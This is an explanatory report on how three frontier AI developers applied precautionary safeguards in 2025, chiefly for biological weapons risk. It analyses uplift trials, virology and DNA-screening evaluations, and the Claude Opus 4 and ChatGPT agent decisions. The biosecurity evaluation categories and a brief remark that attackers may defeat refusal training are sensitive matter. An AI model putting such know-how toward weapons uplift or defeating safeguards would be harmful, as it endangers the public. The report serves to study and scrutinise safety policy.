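# Precautionary safeguards in the 2025 frontier AI releases: acting on early warnings before a danger threshold was confirmed

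## Capability thresholds and the warnings set below them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a small number of companies build them. Several of these companies have published safety frameworks, policies that name a dangerous ability, describe how the company will test for it, and commit the company to stronger protections once a model has it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, also have frameworks. Anthropic describes the principle as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, certain safeguards must be in place.

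The principle is simple as long as everyone can tell whether the "if" condition has been met. In 2025, the three companies had models for which this was unclear. Tests showed that a model was close to the dangerous level, or could not rule out that it had reached it, and the companies had to decide what to do before anyone knew whether it had.

### Testing for a dangerous ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can help a person cause severe harm. Most of the 2025 cases concern biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) divides the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). Domain experts write test questions for each stage, including some on troubleshooting laboratory work. In other evaluations, experts probe the model for weeks, or volunteers attempt a planning task with its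 help.

Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal is not evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) justifies this by assuming that attackers may find prompts that defeat the refusals or may steal the model.

Tests with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. Developers report uplift as a ratio or a difference, and the same ratio can describe very different results. If a group without the model completes 20 per cent of a task and a group with it completes 50 per cent, the uplift is 2.5 times, or 30 percentage points. If the groups instead complete 2 and 5 per cent, the uplift is still 2.5 times, but the difference is only 3 percentage points and neither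 group has come close to finishing the task.

Evaluations also differ in what their results can prove. A rule-out test is easier than the real task, so a low enough score shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A high score proves much less, since a model can answer textbook questions on virology and still be unable to guide a beginner through the work. A rule-in test is harder, and a high enough score on it is good evidence that the model has the ability. Many models will score too high on the rule-out test to be cleared, but not high enough on the rule-in test to show that they have the ability. A framework needs a rule for these models, and the three companies differ mainly in the rule they chose.

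### What the thresholds say

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The three companies set their biological thresholds at roughly the same point, where a model starts to enable people to make a weapon they could not have made alone.

A model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic compares this with what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In the biological and chemical category, a model is High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools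 available in 2021, and Critical if, among other things, it would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a model reaches the first CBRN level if its help substantially increases the ability of an actor with few resources to cause a mass-casualty event, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), which replaced it on 22 September, widened the group to actors with low to medium resources and made the test whether the uplift adds expected harm "at severe scale".

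None of these definitions includes a numerical test score. The words "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial" leave the developer to decide which test result corresponds to the threshold, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote that its comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. The threshold concerns what people could do in the world, which a test score may overstate or understate.

A threshold calls for two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a released model, through refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model on other machines without the filters or monitoring. For this reason, Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Standard, which the company requires at CBRN-3, covers both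 deployment and security. OpenAI also requires both kinds of safeguards at High, and Google recommends a security level for each CCL and a separate review of the deployment safeguards.

### Why a developer would act early

Safeguards applied below a capability threshold have drawbacks, and they can seem to offer no benefit if the danger begins at the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters may occasionally block legitimate questions, and Google weighs the strictness of its security levels against how much they would hinder innovation. The case for applying safeguards early rests on the limits of testing and on timing.

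Other people may get more out of a model than its testers did by writing better prompts, connecting it to better tools, or training it further on their own material. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Anthropic asks its testers to allow for the possibility that someone steals or fine-tunes the model in the months after the test, but says such effects are very difficult to estimate. A model that scores just below a threshold when tested may thus exceed it after a determined group has worked on it.

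Developers also test at intervals. Anthropic's policy requires a full assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This means at least four times the effective compute (a measure that combines raw training computation with improvements in method) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. A successor finished four months later with three times the effective compute meets neither condition, so it needs no full test unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, asks for one. The first model's clearance then has to hold for the second as well, which it can do only if the first was some distance below the threshold. If a model is just barely below, the officer may allow less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures are ready. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three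 months to six in October 2024, arguing that the shorter one pushed teams to run evaluations often instead of improving them. That is a reasonable trade, but the longer interval requires a larger margin below the threshold.

Safeguards also take time to build. A filter has to be trained, tested by skilled attackers, and repaired, and security controls involve every system that handles the weights. A company that started building safeguards only once a test confirmed the danger would have to hold back a finished model or release it without them. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal decision. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its 2025 decision, saying that acting early let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

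The warning margin is the gap between the result at which a developer acts and the threshold itself. The arguments above show only that it should be wider than zero. Developers used such margins in 2025, although no one claimed to know how wide they should be. Anthropic's earlier policy had called for a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require". It kept such a buffer as an aspiration.

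### Anthropic: the burden of proof lies on safety

Anthropic's rule first sets four requirements for the evidence on a new model. The company must have identified the likely routes to harm. Its tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills needed to cause that harm. Testers with the resources of a realistic attacker must have failed to get useful help from the model. The company must also forecast, at least informally, how far the results could rise before the next round of testing. Staff collect this evidence in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it shows that the model is "sufficiently below" the threshold.

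If testing shows that the model is below the threshold, the ordinary protections, called the ASL-2 Standard, remain in place. If it does not, the company commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." The company must then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model does not need the next level, ASL-4. If it cannot apply the safeguards immediately, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or substituting a weaker model in one field. If those measures are not possible either, it must withdraw the model.

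The safeguards therefore apply when the risk has not been ruled out, whether because the model is dangerous or because it is hard to test. Anthropic anticipated the second case in a footnote to the policy, writing that there may be a substantial period in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction, and so chooses to apply the safeguards.

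When the company announced the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, it said that stronger safeguards are required whenever it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. In the same announcement, it presented the step as one that the policy "allows", a case of erring on the side of caution. These descriptions are in some tension, and the first fits the wording of version 2.2 better. The executives have discretion in judging whether the proof has failed, but once they judge that it has, they must apply the stronger safeguards.

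### OpenAI: a committee weighs the evidence

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If the model has not crossed the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It may also find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful help from the model) or a laboratory study by outsiders.

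The classification decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are, so an indicative score does not settle it either way. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision.

Once a model is classified as High, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, and commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

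OpenAI's framework has no instruction for a model that may or may not be High. Under Anthropic's policy, executives must treat a model as having crossed a threshold if they can't determine whether it has. Under OpenAI's, the advisory group reviews all the evidence and investigates further if needed. The group can recommend High safeguards as a precaution, since the list of possible next steps is open-ended, but the framework doesn't require it to.

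### Google: an alarm below the critical level

Google builds a margin into its "early warning evaluations" by setting an alert threshold, a result designed to flag when a CCL "may be reached before the evaluations are run again". The margin therefore depends on the time between evaluations. Google says it may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" has become too thin. Neither version of the framework gives the size of the buffer.

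After an alert, Google does a second assessment of how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL), with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan may include the safeguards meant for the CCL, or only more testing if the model is still far from that level.

Version 3.0 kept this sequence and made the second decision more explicit. Google determines whether the model "has met or will meet" a CCL. If the assessment indicates that the model has reached no CCL, Google deems the risk acceptable for release and further development. If the model has reached a CCL for misuse, Google needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. An internal body must find that argument adequate before external release. Version 3.0 dropped version 2.0's statement that a response plan might put deployment or development on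 hold if available safeguards were not sufficient. However, the review before release can have the same effect for a model that has reached a CCL.

An alert therefore requires Google to investigate and plan, but does not by itself trigger any particular safeguard. This is the clearest difference from Anthropic's rule.

All three companies leave themselves some room to relax their requirements in response to competitors. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk. OpenAI would lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would stay more protective than the other developer. Google considers the protections on comparable public models as one factor in judging its own. These were the rules in 2025, and Anthropic and Google have since revised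 theirs, most recently in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

### The same score under each rule

In a hypothetical case, a biology test is scored from 0 to 100, and specialists judge that the dangerous ability begins at 80. A new model scores 74. Because the test has few questions and results vary between runs, the score has a margin of error of 8 points, so the model's true level could be anywhere from 66 to 82.

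Under Anthropic's rule, the company must apply the ASL-3 safeguards unless it can show that the model is sufficiently below 80. The range includes 80, so the company would need other evidence to show this.

Suppose OpenAI has set its indicative threshold at 80. The model has not crossed it, so the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High, and OpenAI may release it without the High safeguards. The group could also order a deep dive, or decide from other evidence that the model is High. If the threshold were 70 instead, the model would have crossed it, and the group could not rule out High from the score alone.

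In this example, Google has set its alert threshold at 70, so a score of 74 sets off the alert. Experts examine the model and find that it has not reached the CCL. Under the response plan, Google then tests the model more often and starts work on safeguards early. It can release the model in the meantime.

A worse test might give the model a score of 65, plus or minus 16 points, for a range of 49 to 81. Google's alert would not trigger, because 65 is below 70, and OpenAI's group would see a score well below 80. Anthropic would still have to act, because it still could not rule out 80. Its margin widens as the evidence gets poorer, which gives the company a reason to build better tests, but also means that weak tests could keep expensive safeguards around a harmless model for a long time. Google's margin is clear and fixed in advance, but it is only as good as the guess about progress used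 to set it. OpenAI's margin can take account of anything, so outsiders cannot work it out beforehand.

Real decisions draw on many tests at once, and none of the companies reduces its threshold to a single score.

### The episodes of 2025

Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 measures. It had released all its earlier models under the ASL-2 Standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models, which reports the pre-release tests, calls the move a "precautionary, provisional action", because the company could not clearly rule out the risks that the ASL-3 Standard addresses. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

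Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes this classification, too, as a precaution, taken without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI repeated this reasoning almost word for word for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. Google's reports on Gemini followed its own framework and described reaching an alert threshold set below a CCL.

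Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions are cases of precautionary activation, because each company applied a threshold's safeguards without having established that its model had reached the threshold. The table distinguishes these decisions from an alert at Google, which is a different kind of warning.

| Model | Date (2025) | Domain | What the developer reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
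| Claude Opus 4 | May | CBRN weapons, chiefly biological | Could not clearly rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 deployment and security measures, as a provisional step |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Biological and chemical | No definitive evidence of High capability; treated as High | Safeguards for High capability |
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | August | Biological and chemical | No definitive evidence of High capability; treated as High | Safeguards for High capability |
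| Gemini models | During the year | Differs by model | Alert thresholds reached | Assessment and response plan under the framework; no automatic safeguards |

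## Claude Opus 4: a test result too close to the limit

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, which kept the ordinary ASL-2 protections. Both had gone through the same biological tests. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but declined to clear Opus 4, so their scores show roughly how far below the CBRN-3 threshold a model had to be for Anthropic to clear it.

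Almost all the evidence concerns biological risks. Anthropic runs no chemical, nuclear or radiological tests of its own. For chemical risks it draws on analysis by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. For nuclear and radiological risks it relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. The two institutes also tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic published none of their findings. It also withheld some of its own thresholds and scores because it considered them too sensitive, though its outside testers received the complete assessment.

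### The planning trial

Anthropic links its decision most directly to a controlled trial of weapons planning. Participants played a hypothetical attacker and had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude without its safeguards, including its research tool and its extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons for longer before answering. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors and gave them no hints on how to use the tools. Deloitte, a consulting firm with biosecurity specialists, graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

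The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing each model group's average score by the control group's, and reports 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had an uplift of 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric. Every participant's plan had critical failures, so probably none would have worked as written.

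Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk. Anthropic concedes that a written plan is a much weaker stand-in for a real attack, which also requires materials, practical skill and persistence. To be conservative, it still used similar limits for the trial, which tested only written plans.

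Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below the 2.8× limit, in the range Anthropic had called acceptable. The company nevertheless concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It was therefore applying a second margin inside the stated limit, which fits the policy's requirement that a model be "sufficiently below" a threshold, but it did not give the size of that margin. Sonnet 4, at 1.70×, was far enough below the limit and Opus 4 was not, so Anthropic stopped being satisfied somewhere between 61 and 90 per cent of the limit. This is a rough estimate, since the company also considered other tests.

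### Limits that no score could reach

The uplift ratio depends on the control group's score as much as on the model. With a control score of 25 per cent, an uplift of 2.8× required a score of 70 per cent, and the Opus 4 group fell 7 percentage points short. A perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4×, so this trial could not have produced the 5× result that Anthropic had associated with significant additional risk, however capable the model was. A 5× result would have required a control score of 20 per cent or less.

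The alternative limit is a raw uplift of 0.8, a term Anthropic does not define. The natural interpretation is the difference between the two groups' scores, which was 0.38 for Opus 4 and 0.17 for Sonnet 4. On that reading, the limit would not solve this problem, because a difference of 0.8 above a control score of 0.25 would require an impossible score of 1.05. It would also be redundant, because a difference of 0.8 is possible only if the control group scores 0.2 or less, and any such result is already an uplift of at least 5×. For example, a control score of 0.1 and a model-group score of 0.9 would give a difference of 0.8 and a ratio of 9×.

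Anthropic may instead have meant that the group using the model scores at least 80 per cent. That score is attainable and, with a control score of 25 per cent, corresponds to an uplift of 3.2×. The limits would then be much closer together than 2.8× and 5×, since a score of 70 per cent would still be acceptable and one of 80 per cent would mean a significant added risk. Opus 4's score of 63 per cent would have been 17 points below the upper limit. This interpretation would give the alternative limit a practical effect, but Anthropic's account does not confirm it.

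Anthropic also does not say what follows from a result between the limits. An uplift of 3.5× would not be acceptable, but it would not count as a significant additional risk by the ratio. Since the company would not clear a model at 2.53×, it presumably would not have cleared one at 3.5×.

The control group's average matters most when a result is near a limit. If that average had been 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the same score of 63 per cent would have put Opus 4 at 2.8×. In a group of 8 to 10 people, one participant scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have lowered the average that much.

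### How uncertain the uplift was

Anthropic does not explain what the figures after the ± sign mean. They could be standard deviations, which describe how much individual participants' scores varied, or standard errors, which describe how far a group's average is likely to be from the average of a very large group. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so for groups of this size it is about a third as large.

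The error on a ratio combines the errors on both scores. To a first approximation,

relative error of the uplift = √[(error of model score ÷ model score)² + (error of control score ÷ control score)²].

For Opus 4, the relative error is √[(13 ÷ 63)² + (13 ÷ 25)²], or 0.56. Most of it comes from the control group, whose error is about half its score. If the published figures are standard errors, the uplift is 2.53 ± 1.4. If they are standard deviations, the error has to be divided by the square root of 8 to 10, which gives 2.53 ± 0.45 to 0.50. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a relative error of 0.58.

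| | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Distance below the 2.8× limit | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Standard error of the uplift, if ± means standard error | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Distance in standard errors | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Standard error of the uplift, if ± means standard deviation | 0.45–0.50 | 0.31–0.35 |
| Distance in standard errors | 0.5–0.6 | 3.1–3.5 |

On either interpretation of the ± sign, the 2.8× limit lies within one standard error of Opus 4's result. The trial could not rule out a true uplift at or somewhat above the limit, so Anthropic was right to call the result close. Sonnet 4 was further from the limit, but how much further depends heavily on which interpretation is correct.

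Standard deviation is the more plausible meaning. If 13 points were the standard error of a control group of 8 to 10 people, the standard deviation of their individual scores would have been 37 to 41 points. On a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of 25, the largest possible standard deviation is about 45 points, and it occurs only when a quarter of the participants have perfect scores and everyone else has zero. Such a split is hard to imagine in a trial in which every participant hit critical failures. (The figures might also be 95 per cent confidence intervals, which would give results between those in the table.)

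The formula is unreliable when the control score is this uncertain, so a second calculation is useful. It compares the model group's score with 2.8 times the control score, which is 70, instead of dividing the two scores. If the published figures are standard deviations, the standard error of that comparison is 12 to 14 points. Opus 4 was 7 points below, again about half a standard error. Sonnet 4 was 28 points below, or slightly more than two standard errors. Researchers conventionally accept that as a real difference, though it is a smaller margin than the three standard errors in the table. If the published figures are standard errors, Sonnet 4 was only 0.7 standard errors below the limit, and the trial alone could not have cleared it either.

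A larger trial could have settled whether Opus 4 was below the limit, but if the ± figures are standard deviations, each group would have needed about 120 people for a result of 2.53× to be two standard errors below 2.8×. With groups of 8 to 10 people, a result has to be well below the limit for a developer to be reasonably confident, and Opus 4's result was too close.

### The other biological tests

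The trial was one of seven kinds of test Anthropic used to judge whether a model needed the ASL-3 protections, and the results for Opus 4 were mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Virology quiz with images | Average expert score, 22.1% | Above | Above |
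| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | Viable designs that evade several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four laboratory-biology tasks | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching human level |
| Expert red-teaming | None; experts' written judgement | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

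The long-form virology tasks produced the most worrying scores. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte and two organisations that work on biosecurity, SecureBio and Signature Science. The model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a long sequence of steps. It has to design a workflow for acquiring a pathogen and write the laboratory protocols, and it succeeds only if it completes every subtask accurately. If the score falls between the rule-out threshold of 50 per cent and the rule-in threshold of 80 per cent, more evaluation is needed.

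Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the rule-in threshold of 80 per cent. Anthropic writes that the model's performance on the two tasks made the company more concerned, but it does not comment on the score being above the threshold or explain whether a model has to exceed 80 per cent on both tasks to count as ruled in. If one task is enough, Opus 4 had met a test that Anthropic designed to show that a model needs ASL-3. The company still maintained that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold.

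There are reasons to discount the 0.83. It is the best of five attempts, and someone without expert knowledge would not know which attempt to trust. The improvement over earlier models came mainly from designing molecular sequences, one part of the task. The task also measures what the model can do with software, whereas the CBRN-3 threshold concerns what a person with basic training could do with the model's help. However, Anthropic presumably knew how it would score the task when it chose 80 per cent, so the evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was somewhat stronger than "cannot rule out" suggests.

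The other tests were less informative. SecureBio's virology quiz combines text with images, and a model gets credit for a question only if it selects all the correct answers and no incorrect ones. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the average expert, so Anthropic considered the quiz saturated, meaning it no longer usefully distinguished between models. Because every recent model exceeds the threshold, the quiz can't rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them.

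The knowledge questions gave the most reassuring result. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions on biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of people at three levels of training, up to a relevant doctorate. Both new models beat the experts on 17 questions, well short of the required 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. But people graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable. The two new models also got the same score, which suggests that the questions didn't measure whatever the trial and the virology tasks were measuring.

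In the DNA screening test, the model designs fragments that should assemble into a pathogenic virus without alerting the companies that make DNA to order. The models could produce designs that assembled or designs that evaded screening, but none did both. The laboratory-biology tasks come from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark. Opus 4 matched or exceeded the human score on questions about protocols, DNA sequences and molecular cloning, but scored well below it on reading figures. Anthropic ran these tasks without search or bioinformatics tools, so the scores may understate what the model could do with such tools.

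Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also red-teamed the models, including helpful-only versions, in long conversations over three days. They then reported whether releasing the models without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at certain steps in acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors, which would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside partners reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

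None of this proves that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to build a weapon, and its failures in the planning trial, the knowledge questions and the screening test are evidence that it couldn't. But the standard in Anthropic's policy is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one task and worried the specialists, so its poor results on a set of questions that people find hard to grade aren't enough to meet that standard.

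### Why Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary protections

Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on virology tests, both above the 0.5 threshold for ruling the ability out. Anthropic required more evaluation for scores in this range, and it still released the model under ASL-2.

Anthropic gives several reasons. Sonnet 4's uplift in the planning trial was 1.70×. Deloitte's specialists judged it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Its improvement on the virology tasks was much smaller than that of Opus 4, and Anthropic states that it remained below the rule-in threshold on them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the new safeguards, makes the stronger claim that the model's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern".

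Sonnet 4 scored below the rule-in threshold, but this does little to rule out dangerous capabilities, because scores between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds are inconclusive. On the second virology task, its score was closer to Opus 4's 0.720 than to the rule-out threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that Sonnet 4 did not approach the thresholds of concern.

The trial and the red-teaming are better reasons, because they are the sort of further evaluation that a middling score is supposed to prompt. But the trial's participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, saved during training, which Anthropic says was "likely less capable" than the released model. The released model's uplift was therefore probably higher than 1.70×, by an unknown amount. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. There is some room for error, because the group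 would have had to score 63 per cent instead of 42 to match the result for Opus 4.

Deloitte's comparison with Sonnet 3.7 helps only if Sonnet 3.7 was well below the threshold. Anthropic had concluded that it was, but had also warned in February that later models might soon come close. A series of such comparisons can mislead, because small improvements from one model to the next can add up to a large one. Anthropic makes this point about one of its other biology tests, warning of a "frog-boiling effect" that can hide the crossing of a threshold.

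Taken together, the evidence made Sonnet 4 much less worrying than Opus 4, and applying ASL-3 only to Opus 4 was a reasonable decision, though still a matter of judgement. If Anthropic had required every test to rule out the ability, it would have had to apply ASL-3 to both models, and arguably to Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on the virology quiz.

### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the ASL-4 protections. For CBRN weapons, the concern at this level is that a model could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, rather than a novice, for example by designing new weapons. Anthropic used three biological tests for this threat and calls its work on it preliminary.

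SecureBio wrote a set of "creative biology" questions, which test the unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, compared with 0.41 ± 0.1 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.37 ± 0.08 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had no passing score for the test, and SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10 per cent. Anthropic therefore treated the result as weak evidence that Opus 4 was not much more capable than Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 would have scored 0.81 if Anthropic had counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because, it argued, an attacker could not tell which answers were correct. The same argument applies to the virology tasks, but there Anthropic reported the best of five attempts, so its scoring was more cautious for ASL-3 than for ASL-4.

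The second test was a set of six computational biology tasks, developed with Faculty.ai, in which the models analysed pathogens using specialist software. On four tasks, all the models were clearly below the rule-out threshold. On the fifth, half of the two new models' answers were above it, and on the sixth, a substantial number were. Anthropic found that models could score very highly on some tasks by finding answers in the scientific literature or recalling them from training, which was not the ability it wanted to measure. Finally, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help specialists develop new biological threats. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged the model about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.

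ASL-4 also applies to models that can automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4 scored well below the company's thresholds on most of the relevant tests, and every Anthropic researcher surveyed internally agreed that it did not meet this standard.

Anthropic was more confident in ruling out ASL-4 for Opus 4 than the individual tests justified. One test had no threshold, another had flawed questions, and the third was one person's opinion. Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on Opus 4's similarity to Sonnet 3.7, which the company had judged to be far from ASL-4. The evidence does support a large difference between ASL-3 and ASL-4, since Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on work relevant to novices and about the same on work relevant to experts.

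### How Anthropic reached and worded the decision

Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model during training, some with safety training and some helpful-only, as well as the versions it intended to release. Different snapshots did better in different fields, so to be conservative, Anthropic compiled the scores of all of them in its Capability Report. Its Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote the report, and a separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised it. The report went to the two executives who made the decision, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

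After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. When it tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. Ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 was not a main aim.

The warning was genuine, as Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 in the trial and on the virology tasks. But the safeguards were ready when the results came in, so treating 2.53× as too close to 2.8× did not force Anthropic to delay the release. This case doesn't show whether the company would have been as strict if it had had no safeguards to apply.

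Anthropic publicly avoided claiming that Opus 4 was dangerous. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the new protections are adequate, covers both models that have crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and models for which Anthropic has not ruled this out. The company adds that it has no solid real-world statistics to quantify the risk, and that confident numerical estimates of the expected harm are not currently feasible.

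Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was less guarded in an interview with TIME. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes him as saying that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The published results, which concern plans and simulated tasks, don't go that far, and every plan in the trial had critical failures. Anthropic also says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Kaplan's remark is best understood as describing a risk the company could not rule out.

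Kaplan explained the decision much as the official documents did. The specific worry was that the model might help a novice terrorist, "someone like Timothy McVeigh", the 1995 Oklahoma City bomber, to make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic did not claim to know that the model was risky, but that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out", and that in such a case the company wanted to lean towards caution. He also said that Opus 4 had performed significantly better in the uplift trials than both Google search and earlier models.

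Anthropic alone judged whether the test result was too close to the limit. Perrigo points out that the policy is voluntary, that the company decides whether it is complying, and that it would face no outside penalty for breaking the policy beyond damage to its reputation. Kaplan said that Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it did not need the stricter protections. Anthropic was still assessing this when it released the model, and warned that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold.

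## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: small gains counted together

Anthropic had a trial result just below a limit it had set in advance, but OpenAI had no comparable figure when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. OpenAI justified the High classification by arguing that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High capability in biology and that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them. The company believed that recent gains could together move a model across the threshold, even though each might appear minor in isolation.

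This argument holds only if OpenAI's models were close to the threshold before July and were still moving towards it. The company's reports from February to August 2025 contain evidence on both points.

### On the cusp since February

The phrase "on the cusp" first appeared on 25 February 2025, in OpenAI's *Deep research system card*. Deep research, a tool that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds, ran on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The system card said that several biology evaluations indicated OpenAI's models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected models to gain this ability "in the near future" and said it was investing more in safeguards to prepare.

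OpenAI nevertheless rated deep research Medium, a level that existed only in its older framework. In biology, Medium meant that a model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Meaningful help for novices would have meant a High rating. Outside experts who saw the test results and had limited use of the model thought it would not fully enable the average novice.

OpenAI made the second statement when it released o3 itself and the smaller o4-mini, on 16 April according to TechTarget. It repeated the February wording, including the forecast. These were the first models OpenAI judged under version 2 of its framework, which it had updated the day before. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither had reached High, so OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, the document in which it argues that its protections are adequate.

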